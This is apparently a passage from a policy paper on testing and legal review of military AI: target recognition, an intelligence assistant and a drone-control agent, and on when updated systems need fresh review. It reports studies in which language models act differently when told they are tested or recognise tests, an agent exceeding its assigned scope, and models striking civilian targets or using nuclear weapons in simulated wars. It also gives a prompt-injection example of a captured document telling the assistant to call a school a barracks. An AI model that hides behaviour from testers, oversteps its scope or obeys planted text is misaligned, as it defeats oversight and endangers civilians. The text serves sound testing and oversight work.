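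For each condition of use, the report should give the number of independent trials, the errors of each kind and the number of simulated trials. It should also list the combinations of conditions that nobody tested, so that the reviewer can exclude them or order more trials. If the reviewer excludes use in dust, somebody has to check that an operator several kilometres away can tell whether there is dust over the search area.

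### Published tests of recognition systems

Few results from real military systems are public, and most of those come through the press. The oldest public results for the US system Maven date from its first months, when it analysed drone video. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the Maven team spent six months on an algorithm to pick out objects in video from ScanEagle drones, then sent it to the Middle East. A week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

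In late 2020 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held the first of its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco recounts in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps went on to develop the Maven Smart System in this series. C4ISRNET reports that soldiers and marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open, then passed the data to a Marine missile system. This showed that the equipment could work together from image to weapon. But it was a very easy test of recognition, and an algorithm that identifies an inflatable tank as a target has arguably been fooled by a decoy.

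A 2021 test by the US Air Force is the best-known example of brittleness. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, describes an experimental program that did well in perfect conditions. It had been trained on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. When the sensor's angle and the number of missiles changed, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its own estimate was 90 per cent. The overconfidence is perhaps more worrying than the low accuracy, because a system that reports low confidence at least warns its user. Air Force Times has since described the 25 per cent as a result in "real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with altered data.

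Air Force Times also cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, on a later version of Maven. That version identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. The earlier figure of 80 per cent probably comes from different objects and images, so the lower figure does not show that Maven deteriorated. Neither figure separates missed targets from false alerts, which is the first thing a legal reviewer would want to know. The data is about two years old, and the software may well have improved since.

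Researchers have better evidence on radar images because many of them use the same public dataset, MSTAR, which contains radar pictures of military vehicles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares recognition methods on MSTAR under standard conditions and under "extended" ones, which differ more from the training pictures. Anyone with the data can repeat such a comparison. But the survey also identifies weaknesses in MSTAR, and a field that tunes its methods to one dataset risks overfitting to it, just as a developer does by repeatedly reusing a test set.

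None of these results shows how often a recognition system would contribute to an unlawful strike. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns more generally that a system's technical measures may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. Armed forces may hold better figures in secret, but the published ones give little reason to assume so.

### What a narrow task leaves open

Because System A's task is narrow, testers can count its errors and other teams can check the count. The Department of Defense's manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, as the most mature area for such testing. The manual explicitly excludes generative AI.

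But a narrow task does not limit what the system will encounter. System A looks for only one kind of vehicle, yet its cameras may see anything in a field, including things nobody thought to photograph. A narrow task also does not make errors rare in total. If System A makes a wrongful attack in 1 of every 2,000 searches, it meets the requirement, but a force that conducts 10,000 searches should expect about five wrongful attacks.

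The harm also depends on what happens after an error. The same recognition software would be far less dangerous if it only flagged vehicles for an analyst. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is separate from its guidebook on AI because removing the operator, or greatly reducing the operator's role, creates its own testing problems. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person, and one, Aero Center, said it does so to protect civilians. The companies have an interest in saying this, but it fits the published accuracy figures.

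Finally, a test can only detect errors that its labels cover. If the crew of an armoured vehicle has climbed out to surrender and System A dives on the vehicle, the testers' software will still record a correct identification.

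## Testing general-purpose systems

Testers of System A, the loitering munition, know roughly which inputs to test because its statement of use lists the terrain, weather and target, all of which they can photograph. System B, the intelligence assistant, accepts anything an analyst types and any reports the analyst attaches, so nobody can list its inputs in advance.

The method for System A doesn't work for System B because it relies on a random sample from known conditions of use. For System B, testers would have to sample from the requests that staff will make next year, including some that nobody has thought of. Two competent teams could draw up different samples and measure different error rates, and neither could prove that its sample was the right one. Boulanin was referring to this kind of AI when he objected that robust evaluation methods were lacking.

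According to Wang and colleagues, evaluators of general-purpose models usually test broad abilities, such as reasoning, with sets of specially written questions, and hope that a good score means the model will do well at real work. Wang and colleagues consider that link "quite tenuous", because the questions often bear little resemblance to the tasks people give models. Further training or different instructions can also change how well a model does on what looks like the same task.

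### Thirty million trials

Suppose a ministry tries to test System B on everything. It lists 50 tasks, 20 contexts (combinations of region, language and type of report) and 10 ways of phrasing each request, which gives 50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 cells. As with System A, showing that the failure rate in one cell is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, so covering every cell takes 29,950,000.

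A ministry could perhaps afford to run 30 million prompts, but someone would also have to judge whether each answer is right. At five minutes an answer, that would take about 2.5 million hours, or nearly 1,400 years of full-time work for one person. Even then, if every cell really failed once in 1,000 trials, about 500 of the 10,000 cells would pass by chance.

The ministry needs far fewer trials if it only wants the overall failure rate. A random sample of 2,995 real requests, all handled correctly, would show that System B fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, however many cells there are. But this sample would leave at least 7,005 cells without any trials. Suppose one cell covers requests to estimate how many people are sheltering in an underground station, these make up 1 in 10,000 requests, and System B always gets them wrong. The sample has only about a 26 per cent chance of including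 one. The error hardly affects the overall rate until the war reaches a city with an underground railway and staff start making these requests every day.

### How far results carry over

Testers may not need to test every cell separately, because results in some cells can help predict results in others. If System B summarises reports well in 19 contexts, it will probably do so in the twentieth. If task, context and phrasing each raise or lower the error rate by a fixed amount, testers have to estimate only 78 numbers instead of 10,000. This shortcut is reliable only if no combination has a much higher error rate than those separate effects predict. For example, System B might summarise well and read Arabic well, but leave out the word "not" when it summarises Arabic reports.

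Published results only partly support this reply. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models recommend military action in 136 scenarios taken from conflicts since 1945, and scored the quality of each decision from 0 to 1. It broke the scores down into 11 categories of terrain, conflict and balance of forces. The nine models ranked in the same order in every category.

The scores themselves carried over less well from open country to cities. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.94 to 0.80, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. A ministry choosing between models could learn a good deal from tests in open country, but a legal reviewer could not use them to establish the error rate in cities.

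Even the ranking of models can change when the tasks differ more. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in crises that could escalate, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Crisis response and arms control both concern nuclear policy, so they are more alike than proposing targets and ordering spare parts are.

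Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single trial is therefore weak evidence even about the exact conditions it tests. A ministry could make System B's answers more consistent by reducing its randomness, but that would not always make them better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

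Pooling results across phrasings seems reasonable if testers choose the phrasings at random, because they then measure the average effect of wording instead of assuming it has none. Pooling results across tasks needs much better evidence than anyone has published.

### Experiments with language models in simulated wars

Researchers have run several experiments on military decisions, all with publicly available models rather than fielded military systems. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated 90 air conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model led six invented nations for 14 turns, and each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets (including a hospital and a refugee camp), and targets with both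 military and civilian uses, such as power stations.

LLaMA-3.1 ordered at least one civilian strike in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90, out of a possible 252 actions. Drinkall used historical cases to estimate the expected civilian casualties from striking each civilian or dual-use target. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

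The exact rates mean little because no human officers played the same game for comparison and, as Drinkall acknowledges, a list on which half the options are strikes may encourage strikes. The models are also old. But the list identified hospitals as hospitals, so a failure to recognise civilian targets does not explain why the models struck them. The rise over time matters for System C, the agent, because a test that stopped after a few steps would miss it.

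*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the law, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. The 21 models tested, mostly small or older ones, had average scores from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. In one question, a planned attack will probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. A model can pick that answer without being able to judge whether a real attack would be proportionate.

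Li and colleagues tested models on scenarios in which the models had to notice the legal problem themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the legal limits 92.0 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so 31.0 to 38.5 per cent of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Models that mentioned the relevant legal limits more often broke them less often, which suggests that the main problem is that models fail to recognise when a rule applies.

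Li and colleagues also automated the scoring. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models applied them by majority vote. These three models were also among the nine being tested. This overlap can hardly explain the wide gap between large and small models, but small differences, such as that between 92.0 and 88.5 per cent, deserve less trust.

### Escalation in 2024 and in 2026

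The best-known experiments on escalation date from 2024. Jensen and colleagues report that Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented nations, often suddenly and in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

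Newer models still escalate in some games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may account for part of the difference.

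Jensen and colleagues found much less escalation than Payne did. Every model they tested chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its responses in the escalation scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Threats to use nuclear weapons were more common, at up to 22 per cent. The set-up probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The models in Payne's study faced a rival that retaliated, and they could lose, whereas those tested by Jensen and colleagues answered one question at a time about what a state should do.

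Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiments with newer models, so their results cannot show whether models have become more or less likely to escalate. The effect of the set-up matters more to a reviewer than the trend, because a headquarters will use a model in its own set-up.

### The software around the model

The software and settings around a model can also change its results greatly. Li and colleagues ran five of the models in their study with and without a mode that makes the model reason at length before answering. They concluded that this reasoning was highly effective at preventing accidental violations of the law. A ministry that turned the mode off to get faster answers therefore could not rely on tests done with it on.

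How the software stores earlier information may matter little when System B summarises three short reports, but it could matter a great deal when System C has to keep track for hours of which streets its drones have searched. If the contractor tests System C with one storage method and the ministry fields it with another, the test score may no longer apply.

Armed forces may also want to compress a model to fit it on a small computer in a vehicle, usually by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues reduced Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, the share of cases in which it stayed within legal limits fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, and its decision-quality score fell from 0.17 to 0.10. The model was already unfit for the job before compression, but the decline is a good reason to repeat the legal tests on the compressed version of any model.

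A few words in the instructions can also change a model's choices. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. DeepSeek-V3.2 then chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8.3 percentage points more often, while most of the other models changed little. They recommend independent tests of any model that an organisation fields with its own instructions, documents and tools. A test report for System B should therefore record the instructions, documents and tools used, as well as the model version.

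### Models that recognise a test

A language model may answer differently when its input looks like a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, military and civilian casualties, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 with this sentence, and it fell for every model.

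The sentence also changed which factor affected the answers most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The relative weight of civilian casualties hardly changed on average, so the shift doesn't show greater concern for civilians. A reviewer who saw only the answers with the extra sentence would be misled about what drives the models' advice.

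Chupilkin told the models about the test, so the experiment does not show that they would recognise one unaided. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, found evidence that models can do so. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test, and they took fewer covert actions when they treated it as one. That work is a year old, but newer models are probably no worse at spotting a test.

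Test material for System B risks being too tidy. Invented reports tend to have made-up place names and one clear problem each, while real ones contain abbreviations, duplicates and pages of irrelevant detail. Testers can replay real past requests with their original reports. They can also run the same cases with and without an announcement that the model is being tested, as Chupilkin suggests. A large difference in the results would be a clear warning, but if there was no difference, the model might still have recognised both versions as tests.

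### Agents that exceed their assigned scope

An agent can complete its task and still do something that nobody authorised. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond the scope it was given for a task, according to The Next Web.

Tests that score only the final result can miss unauthorised actions. Suppose testers ask System C to find a missile launcher and record a pass if it succeeds. It might succeed by taking a drone that a neighbouring unit was using to watch a road full of refugees. Testers therefore need a log of every action, and they should count an unauthorised action as a failure even if System C finds the launcher.

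They should also record the attempts that other software blocks. If System C tries 40 times to send a drone outside its sector and the software stops it every time, that is good evidence that the block works, but it also indicates that the model will probably use any gap in it. System B has fewer ways to exceed its scope because it only writes text, but it could add a target proposal that the analyst did not ask for to a summary.

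### Tests for each kind of use

A ministry can make testing manageable by reducing what it has to test. The draft conditions of use for System B allow three tasks (summarising reports, proposing buildings and proposing equipment) in two languages, which makes six cells instead of 10,000. At 2,995 clean trials per cell, testers need 17,970 trials, or about 1,500 hours at five minutes each. Ten people could do that in about a month. They would choose wordings at random from requests that analysts made in exercises, rather than test each phrasing separately.

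System B will almost certainly make mistakes too often to pass 2,995 trials in a row, so estimating its error rate is more useful. If it gets about 10 per cent of its proposals wrong, a random sample of about 3,500 would give the rate to within about one percentage point. For summaries, testers could add a report that families have moved into a building and count how often System B leaves it out. The results would apply only to reports like those in the test, not to reports in a third language.

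The test should also let System B answer that there is no target. Jensen and colleagues reran some of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation responses and 39 per cent of the others, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, which the original format did not allow. Likewise, if every test case for System B contains a real target, testers cannot find out how often it reports a target that isn't there.

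Counting refusals is a poor substitute for these tests. According to Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but broke the law more often when it did answer. All three commercial models refused scenarios connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused similarly violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. A refusal may depend more on a politically sensitive place name than on the law. Johns and colleagues count refusals as failures because their questions concern lawful conduct and an officer may need the answer.

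Testing System C is slower because each trial is a whole session rather than a single answer. Where it sends a drone at the start affects the information it receives and what it does next, so 200 decisions in one session are much closer to one trial than to 200. Its conditions allow sessions of up to four hours, and 2,995 sessions of that length would require 11,980 hours of simulated operations. The simulated streets, vehicles and families would also have to respond believably to whatever the system does.

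### Attack exercises

In red teaming, specialists try to make the system break its conditions. For System B, they should attack through the reports it reads as well as through the wording of requests. A language model may follow instructions in material it is only supposed to read, a weakness known as prompt injection. An enemy who expects System B to read captured documents could leave behind a document with a hidden instruction to describe a school as a barracks.

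The same trick could do more damage with System C because that system acts on what it reads. A planted message might cause it to send its drones to the wrong side of town, and the officer would then see a draft strike order based on poor coverage. The attacking team should include intelligence officers and military lawyers as well as computer specialists, since writing a plausible false report requires some knowledge of real ones.

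A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, which engineers can often fix, but it does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. If no attack succeeds, the result is even harder to interpret than it is for System A, because the team can try only a tiny fraction of the possible wordings.

### Staged trials

Staged trials introduce a system to real work gradually. System B could start by reading current reports while analysts work without it and nobody acts on its proposals. Testers would compare its proposals with the analysts' and investigate the differences. One intelligence cell could then use it with every proposal double-checked, and more cells could follow if the results were good. This would show how well System B handles real reports and how many of its errors the officers catch. It would provide little evidence about rare disasters, because a small trial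 may not include any.

Old recordings are much less useful for testing System C because they show only what drones saw where they flew. If System C would have sent a drone down a different street, testers can't know what it would have seen. They need to test the system first in a simulation, then with real drones over a training area with actors and vehicles, and then in operations where System C can suggest drone flights but not order them.

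The escalation experiments suggest that these trsessions should last the full four hours, because the models Drinkall tested made worse choices in later turns. They also suggest that some sessions should have a deadline, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under one in Payne's games. A short trial with no time pressure could make System C look safer than it is.

### Monitoring in service

Once officers use System B, the ministry can log real requests, look for uses that nobody tested, and have a second analyst check some of the answers against the original reports. Suppose analysts check ten randomly chosen proposals a day and the error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. After a month, they would expect about 60 errors instead of 30, which would be hard to overlook. After three days, they would expect six instead of three, which could easily be chance, and officers may already have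 approved dozens of strikes.

Monitoring also depends on someone finding out the facts. Investigators may never learn who was inside a building destroyed by a bomb, and officers who reject a proposed target may never learn whether it was real. For System C, the ministry can reliably monitor where the drones flew and which actions the software blocked, but it can't easily monitor what happened in streets that no drone observed. It could send some drones to randomly chosen streets as a check, though commanders short of drones may object.

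### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim and a record of the assumptions. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. They suit general-purpose systems because no single test can carry the whole argument. For System C, the conclusion might be that no strike will follow from one of its draft orders unless an officer has approved it on adequate information. The ministry would then have to support claims such as these:

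| Claim about System C | Evidence | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot launch a weapon. | Engineers inspect every connection, and an attack team tries to get round the limits. | Someone later connects it to a weapon. |
| It uses only its listed drones and stays in its sector. | Logs of full-length sessions, including blocked attempts. | The fielded software differs from the tested software. |
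| Officers can tell where the drones did not look. | Testers create gaps in coverage and count how many officers notice. | Officers are more careful because they know it is a trial. |
| Officers reject most unsound orders. | Testers mix false orders with real ones at a realistic pace. | Orders arrive faster in combat than they did in the trial. |

The claim about launching weapons is the easiest to support, because it does not depend on how the model behaves. The claims about officers are the hardest, because testers will have few participants and misleading information can cause an officer's check to fail even if every technical limit holds. A safety case for System B would depend on its officers in the same way, because its main danger is also a convincing but false account of a target.

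A ministry that wants its system approved may write a persuasive document that leaves out unfavourable results. An independent team should therefore try to refute each claim, with access to the system and all the test data. The legal reviewer can then turn the assumptions the team could not refute into conditions of use, such as a limit on how many orders System C may submit in an hour.

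## When a changed system must be reviewed again

Conditions of use that rest on a safety case are valid only for the version of the system that the team examined. This hardly matters for most weapons. A single review can cover all the artillery shells a factory makes from the same drawings over twenty years, because the last shell should do what the first one did. Software changes far more often. In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja observe that AI needs repeated changes to stay safe and effective. They add that armed forces acquire some of it more like a service than like goods, which complicates a review done at one point in a purchase.

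### What counts as new or modified

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, means and methods and does not mention modified ones. The ICRC's 2006 guide extends review to an existing weapon if a modification alters its function. It also extends review to any weapon that a force modifies after an earlier review, which, taken literally, would include cosmetic changes such as repainting.

Some national rules specify which changes require a new review. Belgium reviews weapons already in its arsenal if a modification, such as an added accessory, alters their function, according to Lieutenant Van Hoofstat on an ICRC blog. An internal rule of the Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review before a "materially modified" weapon enters service. The British rule, which Buchan quotes, is broader and covers any change in a system's use or capability.

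Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, which he would judge case by case. For example, he would require one if engineers modified software that passively defends a state's own networks so that it pursued attackers into theirs. He would not require one for a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel, because he thinks the change does not materially affect how it functions. But a drone that burns less fuel can search for longer, which may be a material change. The fuel saving would not lengthen searches by System A, the loitering munition, because they are limited to 30 minutes.

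These thresholds lead to different results if engineers retrain System A on new pictures of the same vehicle. Its function has not changed, so the Belgian rule would probably not require a review. The British rule would require one if the retraining made the munition better or worse at recognising the vehicle. Buchan's case-by-case test leaves the answer open. It seems best to treat a change as material if it means nobody can still rely on the earlier approval or test evidence. Retraining could then be material even though the function is the same, because the munition may now attack tractors.

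A reviewer may also have to reopen an approval when nobody has modified the system. The ICRC recommends a new review when new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the state has bought it. Crew reports that System A keeps attacking combine harvesters are enough to justify a new review. The ICRC and Buchan also expect one when a state takes on new legal obligations, for instance by joining a treaty that restricts the weapon.

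### Six kinds of change

An approval combines a legal conclusion with test evidence, and a change to the system can undermine the evidence without affecting the legal reasoning. After the retraining, it is still reasonable to conclude that System A may attack this class of vehicle in open country if it makes few enough errors. But nobody has measured the new version's errors, so the approval should not extend to it until someone has.

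| Change | Task-specific system | General-purpose system |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug fix** | The legal conclusion stands. So does the evidence about every part that the fix cannot affect. | The same applies, but fewer parts are separate, because any change in the text that reaches the model may change its answers. |
| **Retraining on new data** | The legal conclusion stands only if new tests confirm the error rates. The old rates lapse. | The same applies to every approved use, including those that the retraining was not meant to affect. |
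| **Replacement of the model** | The system needs a new review, which can reuse the statement of use. Evidence about the warhead and timers stands. | Each approved use needs a new review. Evidence about accounts and connections stands. |
| **New instructions or tools, same model** | This is mostly a matter of settings. A new setting can void the error rates and, with them, the approval. | New instructions void the error rates for the uses they affect. A tool that allows a new kind of action needs a new review. |
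| **Learning in the field** | The legal conclusion and the evidence both lapse once behaviour has changed materially, which may be hard to notice. | The same applies, and notes that the system keeps from earlier sessions can have the same effect. |
| **New use, nothing else changed** | No legal conclusion covers the new use. The evidence holds only for the old conditions. | No legal conclusion covers the new use. General facts about the model still help. |

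The size of a bug fix is a poor guide to its effect. Correcting the timer that disarms System A does not change the recognition software, and engineers can confirm this by checking that the model file is identical. Correcting the code that resizes each camera image may take one line, but it changes every image the model receives.

Retraining can also leave less data for testing, because developers like to add realistic pictures from field trials to the training set. With System B, the intelligence assistant, the greater danger is that making it better at one task makes it worse at another. A ministry might retrain it to write shorter summaries and find that it now leaves out the families on the ground floor.

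Replacing the model is the clearest case for a new review, but the ministry can only act if it knows about the change. With System B, it relies on the supplier to tell it, because the supplier could replace the model while keeping the same text box and product name.

System A's closest equivalent to an instruction is a setting, such as how confident it must be before it dives. Lowering that threshold takes seconds and makes the system attack more tractors, so the conditions of use should specify it. The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues showed that a few added sentences can shift a language model's choices. New tools can matter even more, for example if someone connects System C, the agent, to a weapon.

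A new use is the easiest change to miss, because engineers have nothing to install. A force might ship System A to a snowy country, or analysts might start asking System B for estimates of civilian harm. In both cases the existing test reports remain accurate but don't cover the new use.

### Carrying test evidence from one version to the next

System A needs 2,995 trials without a wrongful attack to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. At 100 trials a day, that takes 30 days. If a new version replaces the old one every 30 days and units use each version from its release, the testers finish on the day the version leaves service, so units never use a version whose trials are complete. At 200 trials a day, units would still use each version for half of its 30 days before its trials were complete.

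The ministry could instead hold each version back for a month of testing, then field it while testers work on the next one. Every fielded version would then have test evidence, but it would be a month old. This is practical for System A, because the ministry can keep a copy of the software. It works for System B only if the supplier lets the ministry keep running an old model. At the same pace, the 17,970 trials for System B's six combinations of task and language would also take 180 days, and the supplier would have released six more versions by then.

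Otherwise the ministry has to carry over some results from the old version. The strongest reason for doing so is that the change cannot affect the part of the system that the results describe, as with the timer. The results of the warhead trials, for example, are as valid for the new version as for the old one.

When the change does affect recognition, testers can replay recordings of the old trials through the new software. This is much faster than flying new trials, but developers may have trained on those recordings or adjusted the software until it passed. A munition also steers itself, so if the new version would have turned earlier, the recordings don't show what its sensors would have picked up.

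Fresh recordings remove the first weakness, and nobody has to label them if testers only compare the two versions. The new version can make a wrongful attack only where the old one would have made it too, or where the two versions behave differently. Therefore:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old version passed all of its 2,995 trials, and the two versions make the same decisions in 2,995 fresh recordings drawn at random from the conditions of use. The old failure rate and the rate of disagreement are each below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, so the new failure rate is below 2 in 1,000 with at least 90 per cent confidence. The confidence is lower because either of the two figures could be wrong.

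The allowance for disagreement adds up over successive updates. If testers compare each version only with the one before, the limit rises to 11 in 1,000 after ten updates, even if they never see a disagreement. They should compare each version with the last one that went through full trials, and repeat the full trials from time to time.

A few live trials are still worthwhile because they test the complete munition. Testers could run 299 in three days, and if none failed, the trials would show a failure rate below 1 in 100. They would almost certainly expose a version that fails once in 20 searches, but a version that fails once in 200 would have a 22 per cent chance of passing them all.

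A better overall score does not justify carrying over any findings from the earlier review. The version of System A's recognition software described earlier made 57 of its 60 errors at dusk and only 3 in 800 daylight images. A retrained version might make only 30 errors in total, but if 20 of them came in daylight, a commander who followed the old advice to avoid dusk would face nearly seven times as many errors as before.

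Comparison is harder with System B. Two versions will rarely word a summary identically, so someone has to judge whether the difference matters. The same model also gives inconsistent answers, as it did on most of the escalation prompts in the nuclear benchmark. Testers would first have to measure how often the old version's answers conflict with each other, then check whether the two versions' answers conflict more often than that in each approved use. If the supplier has replaced the whole model, there is little reason to expect the old error rates to hold.

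### What reviewers of cyber tools do

Reviewers of cyber tools have dealt with constant modification for longer than reviewers of AI have. Vestner and Borgesano explain in their Lieber Institute article that forces may have to modify a cyber tool often, sometimes during active hostilities, and may then need to review it repeatedly. The Tallinn Manual would require a new review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that don't alter the tool's operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano suggest the same standard for AI, though they concede that significant and minor changes are hard to tell apart in practice.

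Cyber reviews also tend to be less formal, and the lawyer who advises the commander may carry them out. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* considers a similar arrangement for the US Army, in which headquarters would review a base system once and lawyers in the theatre of operations would review modifications to it. The article also calls for a stricter definition of a substantial modification, and raises the question of when retraining a reviewed system on new enemy tactics would count as one.

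Dividing the work this way would be sensible for changes whose effects people can understand from a description, such as a smaller search area. An engineer who modifies a cyber tool usually knows which lines changed and what they do, but retraining may alter millions of a model's parameters at once, and only tests will show whether the effects are minor. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge, or access to the experts, to review complex AI on the battlefield. A theatre lawyer could still review the change using a comparison of the old and new versions, but somebody at home would have to produce it quickly.

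### Weapons that learn in the field

Some systems could keep learning after a force has fielded them. Buchan warns that even comprehensive testing of these systems has limits, because they can acquire new behaviour throughout their lifetime, some of it unlawful. Vestner and Borgesano think states must apply greater diligence to systems that learn, since the results of learning may be unpredictable.

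Lawyers disagree about whether this calls for continuous review. *A Functional Approach* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, describes reviews that run through a weapon's whole life. They start with early advice to the designers, followed by a formal decision before use in conflict and then a "governance stage" of monitoring whether the weapon remains lawful in service. Australia has revised its internal guide to cover the whole life of an autonomous weapon. Buchan argues that Article 36 does not require continuous review, only a new review when something material changes.

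Copeland and Buchan disagree less than they seem to, because Copeland describes what states may choose to do and Buchan describes what the treaty obliges them to do. Buchan's rule also needs something like Copeland's monitoring. Everyone knows a system has changed when a contractor delivers a new version, but if the system learns a little every day, somebody has to measure its behaviour regularly to find out whether the change has become material.

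Learning also makes it unclear what the testers are testing. If 500 munitions leave the factory with identical software and each learns from its own searches, they may be 500 slightly different systems after a month. Testers could examine the learning process instead, by running it through many simulated campaigns and checking the system each one produces. But each campaign would count as only one trial, so 2,995 trials would require 2,995 campaigns. The simulation would also have to predict what the munition will learn from real enemies.

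Preventing the munitions from learning on their own is usually simpler. They can record what they see, engineers can retrain the software at home, and the ministry can release the result as a numbered version. Field learning then becomes ordinary retraining, which testers know how to handle, but the response is slower when an enemy changes its camouflage. States have also addressed learning during use in a draft international text on autonomous weapons.

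Language models rarely retrain themselves in use, but a system built on one can store notes and read them later. If System B records that officers keep rejecting proposals that mention families, it might stop mentioning families. Clearing the notes at the end of each shift would prevent this, but would make the system somewhat less convenient for analysts.

### The US counter-drone memorandum

A US memorandum to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems includes a rule on material change. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026. According to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the armed services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days after the reviewer receives the necessary information.

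The material-change rule covers safety reviews, not legal reviews, but the services must share completed legal reviews with each other. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, reports that approving officials must also use test results and configurations that another service or federal agency has already cleared. Buchan's warning that a buyer cannot rely on another government's review does not apply here, because all these bodies belong to one state. If the Army has thoroughly tested a jammer, the Navy gains little by repeating the tests on an identical one.

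Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes to who handles the paperwork. Services now send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work. The new copy also drops a sentence about a "fielding review" that a deputy general counsel was to help coordinate. The other edits remove the same official, so the deletion may not mean that the fielding review itself has been dropped.

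How well the rule suits AI depends largely on what "configuration" means. Suppose a counter-drone gun passes its safety review and the contractor then retrains its recognition software. If the configuration includes the exact version of the model, the gun is now a different system and the ban on repeat reviews does not apply. If it means only the hardware and the product name, the update needs no new review unless someone identifies a new risk, which is unlikely without new tests. For learned software, it would be safer to presume that a changed model creates a new risk until a comparison with the tested version suggests otherwise.

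The ten-day period need not make a review less thorough, because it starts only when the lawyer has the necessary information, and the testers could have spent months working beforehand. Ten days is ample for reading a comparison of two versions of a familiar weapon but short for reviewing an unfamiliar one, although the word "generally" leaves some room. The deadline is more likely to affect what information is considered necessary, since requesting another 2,995 trials would add a month and the memorandum requires an explanation for a delay.

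ExecutiveGov reports that non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, will not undergo extensive review. This fits the narrow American definition of what needs legal review. That definition could also exempt software that labels an approaching aircraft as a hostile drone, even if the gun crew relies on that label when it fires.

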